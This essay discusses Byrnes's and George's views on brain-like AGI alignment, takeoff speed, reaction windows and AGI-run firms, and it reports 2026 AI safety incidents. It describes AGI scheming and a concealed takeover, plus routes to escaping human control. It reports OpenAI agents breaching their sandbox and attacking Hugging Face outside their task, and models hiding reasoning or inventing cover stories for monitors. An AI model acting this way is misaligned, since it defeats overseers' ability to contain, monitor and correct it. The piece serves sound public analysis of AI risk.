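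If that person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their pain is unpleasant, while for an enemy it is the other way round. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes us want to be liked. It tends to fire most strongly when a friend has just turned and made eye contact with us, and at such moments the friend is often thinking about us. So when we see a friend pleased, the friend is often pleased with us.

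In 2025 he turned to what this might mean for AGI. *Reward Function Design* claims that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually lead to scheming, in which the AI pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to do something terrible. He calls these reward functions "behaviorist" and contrasts them with ones that depend on what happens inside the system. The circuit for compassion is the second kind, because it rewards a person for what they think about a friend's feelings, whether or not anyone is watching.

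A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubted that any single score, however clever, could stay safe under heavy optimisation in an open-ended world, and thought designers would also have to work on the training environment, constraints and ways of inspecting the system. Byrnes thinks the reward function is the most important thing for programmers to get right, but he doesn't claim it would be enough on its own.

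In his review of 2025, Byrnes admitted that he had solved little. He compared the year to wading through waist-deep mud and said that both of his general plans had "severe issues". One is to give an AGI a particular desire directly, such as wanting to invent a better solar cell, but the desire might not survive years of further learning. The other is to give it something like human social instincts. His main worry about this plan is that the instincts may work well only in someone who lives at human speed among people of roughly equal power.

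The *Notes*, from July 2026, develop the plan based on social instincts further. An AGI rewarded only for other people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Rewarding it for approval too could counter this by making it proud of being honest and respecting what people want, but could also produce a flatterer. Byrnes's favourite idea is to start with a strong dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and admits it resembles him. It would study the dangers of superintelligence and explain the options to people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem worse.

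None of this has had a proper experimental test. The rodent studies support Byrnes's view of where some social drives are located, but they don't show that his circuit for compassion exists. He is most confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He suggests looking for the flag that marks the thought of another person by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying those places one by one. In late 2025 he was still asking for data on the brain's wiring and other experiments to support what he called "armchair hypothesizing". Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees with him that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the steering system teaches the rest of the brain, but this supports the research direction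 without testing the circuit.

Work on motivation might also bring AGI sooner. Byrnes argued in his reply to Hawkins that an AGI can't learn much without motives. If he is right, research on motives might supply a part that George's machine would need. This risk is greatest for drives such as curiosity, which make a system learn better. It is smaller for compassion, because his example of the sociopath suggests that a capable mind can do without it. His favourite plan for 2026 relies on a dislike of confusion, which seems closer to curiosity. He would probably say that this adds little to the risk, because he thinks any system pursuing a goal will want to avoid confusion anyway.

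Byrnes acknowledges that good intentions don't guarantee good results. He says nearly everyone in AI safety thinks that many of the others are working on projects that would make things worse if they succeeded, and that they probably think this about him. He also asks readers not to start AGI companies believing they would be more careful than everyone else. He thinks OpenAI and Astera's own AGI effort began that way, and that the growing number of such projects has only made things worse.

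## Would there be time to react?

George repeatedly told Faggella that AGI won't develop infinitely fast, so people will be able to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes replies that a process can be finite and still be too fast. He points out that a supernova also releases a finite amount of energy, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone near it. He wants to know how long people would have to act after seeing the danger.

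### The reaction window

Byrnes agrees that there is a big gap between today's technology and an AGI that could cause a catastrophe. But he doubts that people will use most of the time before such an AGI arrives, because they won't be paying attention. He cares about the reaction window, which starts when a new kind of AI outperforms LLMs and every other technique, and also causes new problems that are obvious to everyone. It ends when the AI can escape human control for good. In 2024 he guessed that the window might last a couple of years, and could plausibly be zero.

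Byrnes gives George himself as an example of this lack of attention. Only a tiny fraction of neuroscientists and AI researchers follow George's papers, and politicians don't follow them at all. Byrnes was fairly sure that George's algorithms held the record on a benchmark or two, but that hadn't drawn more attention to them. George is better known now that Astera funds him. But LLMs have also improved a great deal since 2024, so a new algorithm has to do more to stand out. If Byrnes is right about how such algorithms develop, this leaves less time to react.

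In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that once a brain-like system does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Thirty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in a year if it divided neatly among them. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a forecast based on LLMs, which puts the research needed between the same two points at millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take at most two calendar years and doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

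Byrnes expects so little further work because of how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs imitate human text, which makes them useful early but also makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have no such head start and would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

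Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train such a system. In that case tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one, and governments couldn't prevent it by watching a few large data centres. A group with a long lead could keep its algorithm secret and use that time for careful testing, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

### The case for a longer window

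Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* that the transition would be slower. He expects weaker versions of a new algorithm to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs and trained partly by imitation. They would probably run on enormous computer clusters. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

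On this view, making the algorithm efficient is the slow step, because an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Greenblatt also disputed the lesson from AlphaZero. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation, and noted that chess and Go programs had spent many years within the human range.

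Another participant argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the cortex's algorithm would combine many innovations, perhaps twenty. Researchers who found them one by one would get a series of gradually better systems. Someone else answered that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece. Byrnes accepted that weaker versions could come first, but he doesn't expect them to do anything LLMs can't until the algorithm is nearly complete.

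All of this depends on an algorithm that nobody has seen. Byrnes says he isn't defending his estimate of the computing power in that post. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the claim of a sudden arrival. Another reader hoped that brain-like systems would "learn badly before they learn well", so that people would see them improving and take the danger seriously.

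Greenblatt's point about expensive early versions is more convincing, because companies already own huge data centres and would have good commercial reasons to try a promising but inefficient algorithm. But the same data centres would also let them scale it up quickly. There would probably be some time to react, but "more than a year" is still much less than the many years of public milestones that George described in 2016.

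The window would also last longer if an escaped AGI still depended on people for electricity and chips. Byrnes points out that Stalin took control of Russia because he was good at winning allies, even though he couldn't run its economy or beat everyone else in a fight. An AGI could gain a secure position first and build robots afterwards. Byrnes thinks a few robots with solar panels could eventually rebuild an industrial economy. One sceptic who had expected power cuts to stop such an AGI conceded that it could do this if it didn't rely on the grid, though "painfully and slowly".

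### How long training would take

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would go from knowing nothing to the competence of an adult in months, rather than developing at a child's pace. He expects it to read, think and watch videos perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and to practise physical skills in a simulation that also runs fast.

To illustrate, suppose that adult competence takes twenty years of experience, or 240 months:

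240 / 10 = 24 months

240 / 100 = 2.4 months

Running copies in parallel would shorten this time further. Byrnes imagines ten copies that each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they have learned. If ten copies could split half of the learning in the slower case among them, the total would fall from 24 months to 12 + 12/10 = 13.2 months.

By 2025 he had shortened his guess to "maybe a couple weeks", based on a combined speed-up of 100-fold or more. Fitting twenty years (about 1,040 weeks) into two weeks would take a speed-up of about 520-fold.

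These calculations rest on weak assumptions. Nobody knows whether a machine would need twenty years' worth of experience, or whether copies of a brain-like system could merge their learning without losing much of it. Faster thinking doesn't speed up cell growth or customers' replies, and Byrnes accepts that a simulation can't capture everything about the real world. The calculations also assume that the first training run works. Ten consecutive runs at 2.4 months each would take two years, although Byrnes expects developers to do much of this work before anyone else is paying attention.

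### Why time might not be enough

Byrnes doesn't think people would necessarily use the time well. When someone says that "we" would stop building AGIs until they were safe, he asks who "we" is. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons and secretly continued its huge weapons programme. A company that takes risks with AGI would keep the profits if things went well, but everyone would suffer if the AGI escaped. The technical problem might also stay hard. Having plenty of cancer patients to study helps doctors, but they still can't reliably cure most of them. Byrnes worries that having AGIs to test would help in the same limited way.

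He calls another obstacle the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it. People who plan a coup often wait until they expect to win, so there may be no feeble attempts beforehand. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that brain-like AGI will scheme in the same way unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first.

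This is a serious problem for George, who relies on small failures to warn people about large ones. But to avoid detection, an AGI would have to become good at hiding its aims before it did anything that revealed them. If early versions are clumsy, people might catch some of them.

### Could AGI remain a tool?

George wants AGI to serve people as a tool. Byrnes often asks people who hope for this whether they expect AGIs eventually to found and run almost all companies. Even if an AGI were only as good at business as the best human founders, its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. A law against AGI-run companies might just lead to human frontmen who sign whatever the AGI decides.

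Most people might prefer to run their own businesses and ask an AGI for advice. Byrnes calls this "a beautiful vision for the future" but thinks a single person could spoil it. He imagines a conglomerate called "Everything, Inc.", whose owner has millions of AGIs find opportunities and start tens of thousands of businesses. One AGI has robots building solar cells in the desert, while another gets permits for a gas station in Hoboken. The company spends its enormous earnings on chips for more AGIs. The same thing could happen gradually, as many competing firms each cut back a little on human oversight.

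Byrnes thinks calling these AGIs tools stretches the word too far. The best argument for calling them tools is that they would work for the company's owners, and shareholders already own businesses whose daily work they can't follow. But in his view, finding out what even one of the AGIs was doing, and why, would be a massive research project, and a firm that stopped to check would lose to competitors that didn't.

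Shareholders don't need to understand everything a manager does, though, as long as they can dismiss him. The same could be true of AGIs, but only if they accepted dismissal. Making sure of that is part of the technical alignment problem, and calling the AGIs tools won't make them obey if nobody solves it. If someone does, the AGIs at Everything, Inc. could serve people well, although people would hardly be running the company.

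### What happened in 2026

The past year's incidents involved LLMs, so they are only indirect evidence about brain-like AGI. They do show how companies and governments react when AI systems get out of control.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* reported that one agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but went ahead because the task seemed impossible and other agents were already attacking. Outside investigators had so much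 evidence to read that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

The break-in took OpenAI officials by surprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), but the company then moved quickly. On August 7 it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and paused some of the work (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). On August 18 it announced it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for concern. Constantin's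 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's chief executive told Axios that week, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on. He also said, "It has all gone quite well so far."

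In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published late that September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses and had acknowledged that isolated computing environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models.

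Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

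American authorities have mostly used existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026).

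Some states also have laws written for AI developers. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and from January New York will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act," November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," July 2026). California's law took effect six months before the break-in, so it is an example of planning ahead.

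Nothing comparable exists at the federal level. When Astra came out, Axios noted that no federal agency was required to oversee the companies' race towards superintelligence. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...").

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company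 may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests.

George can fairly say that people noticed the problem and acted on it. OpenAI delayed valuable training and published its findings, and the agents left plenty of evidence instead of waiting to act until they were sure of winning. Agents may not keep leaving such evidence for long. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

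Byrnes can point out that development continued. OpenAI released its first model with critical hacking abilities within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic now have much stronger models that they struggle to control, including the Anthropic model that produced the Riemann proof. The reaction was fast, but it consisted mostly of better containment and monitoring, which don't give a model good motives.

LLMs are also a fairly easy case. A few famous companies build the strongest ones in data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators can still read much of the models' reasoning. If Byrnes is right about the computing power, a brain-like AGI could come from a small group that nobody is watching. The past year should help in one respect, because more people now take seriously the idea that an AI system can escape from a test. They might react sooner to a new kind of AI, if they hear about it in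 time.

### When waiting works

A simple test, which neither Byrnes nor George has proposed, makes it easier to see what each of them needs to be true. Suppose that solving alignment takes T years, that researchers can do a share p of this work in advance, and that the reaction window lasts W years. Waiting works if

T ≤ W,

and preparing works if

(1 − p)T ≤ W.

If alignment takes ten years and the window lasts two, waiting for the window to open would leave too little time. At least 80 percent of the work would have to be done beforehand. That share would fall to half with a five-year window and rise to all of the work with no window. One 90-day delay of the kind Amodei proposes would lengthen a two-year window to about 2.25 years, which would lower the necessary share only from 80 to about 78 percent.

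Nobody knows any of these numbers. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the work, but it relies heavily on experience with LLMs and counts effort in person-years, while the test needs calendar time. Preparation could still work even if 90 percent of the useful hours come at the very end, as Byrnes guesses they might. Thousands of people could share those hours if they already knew what to build and test, whereas the slower conceptual work could take up most of the ten years, so p could be well above 0.1.
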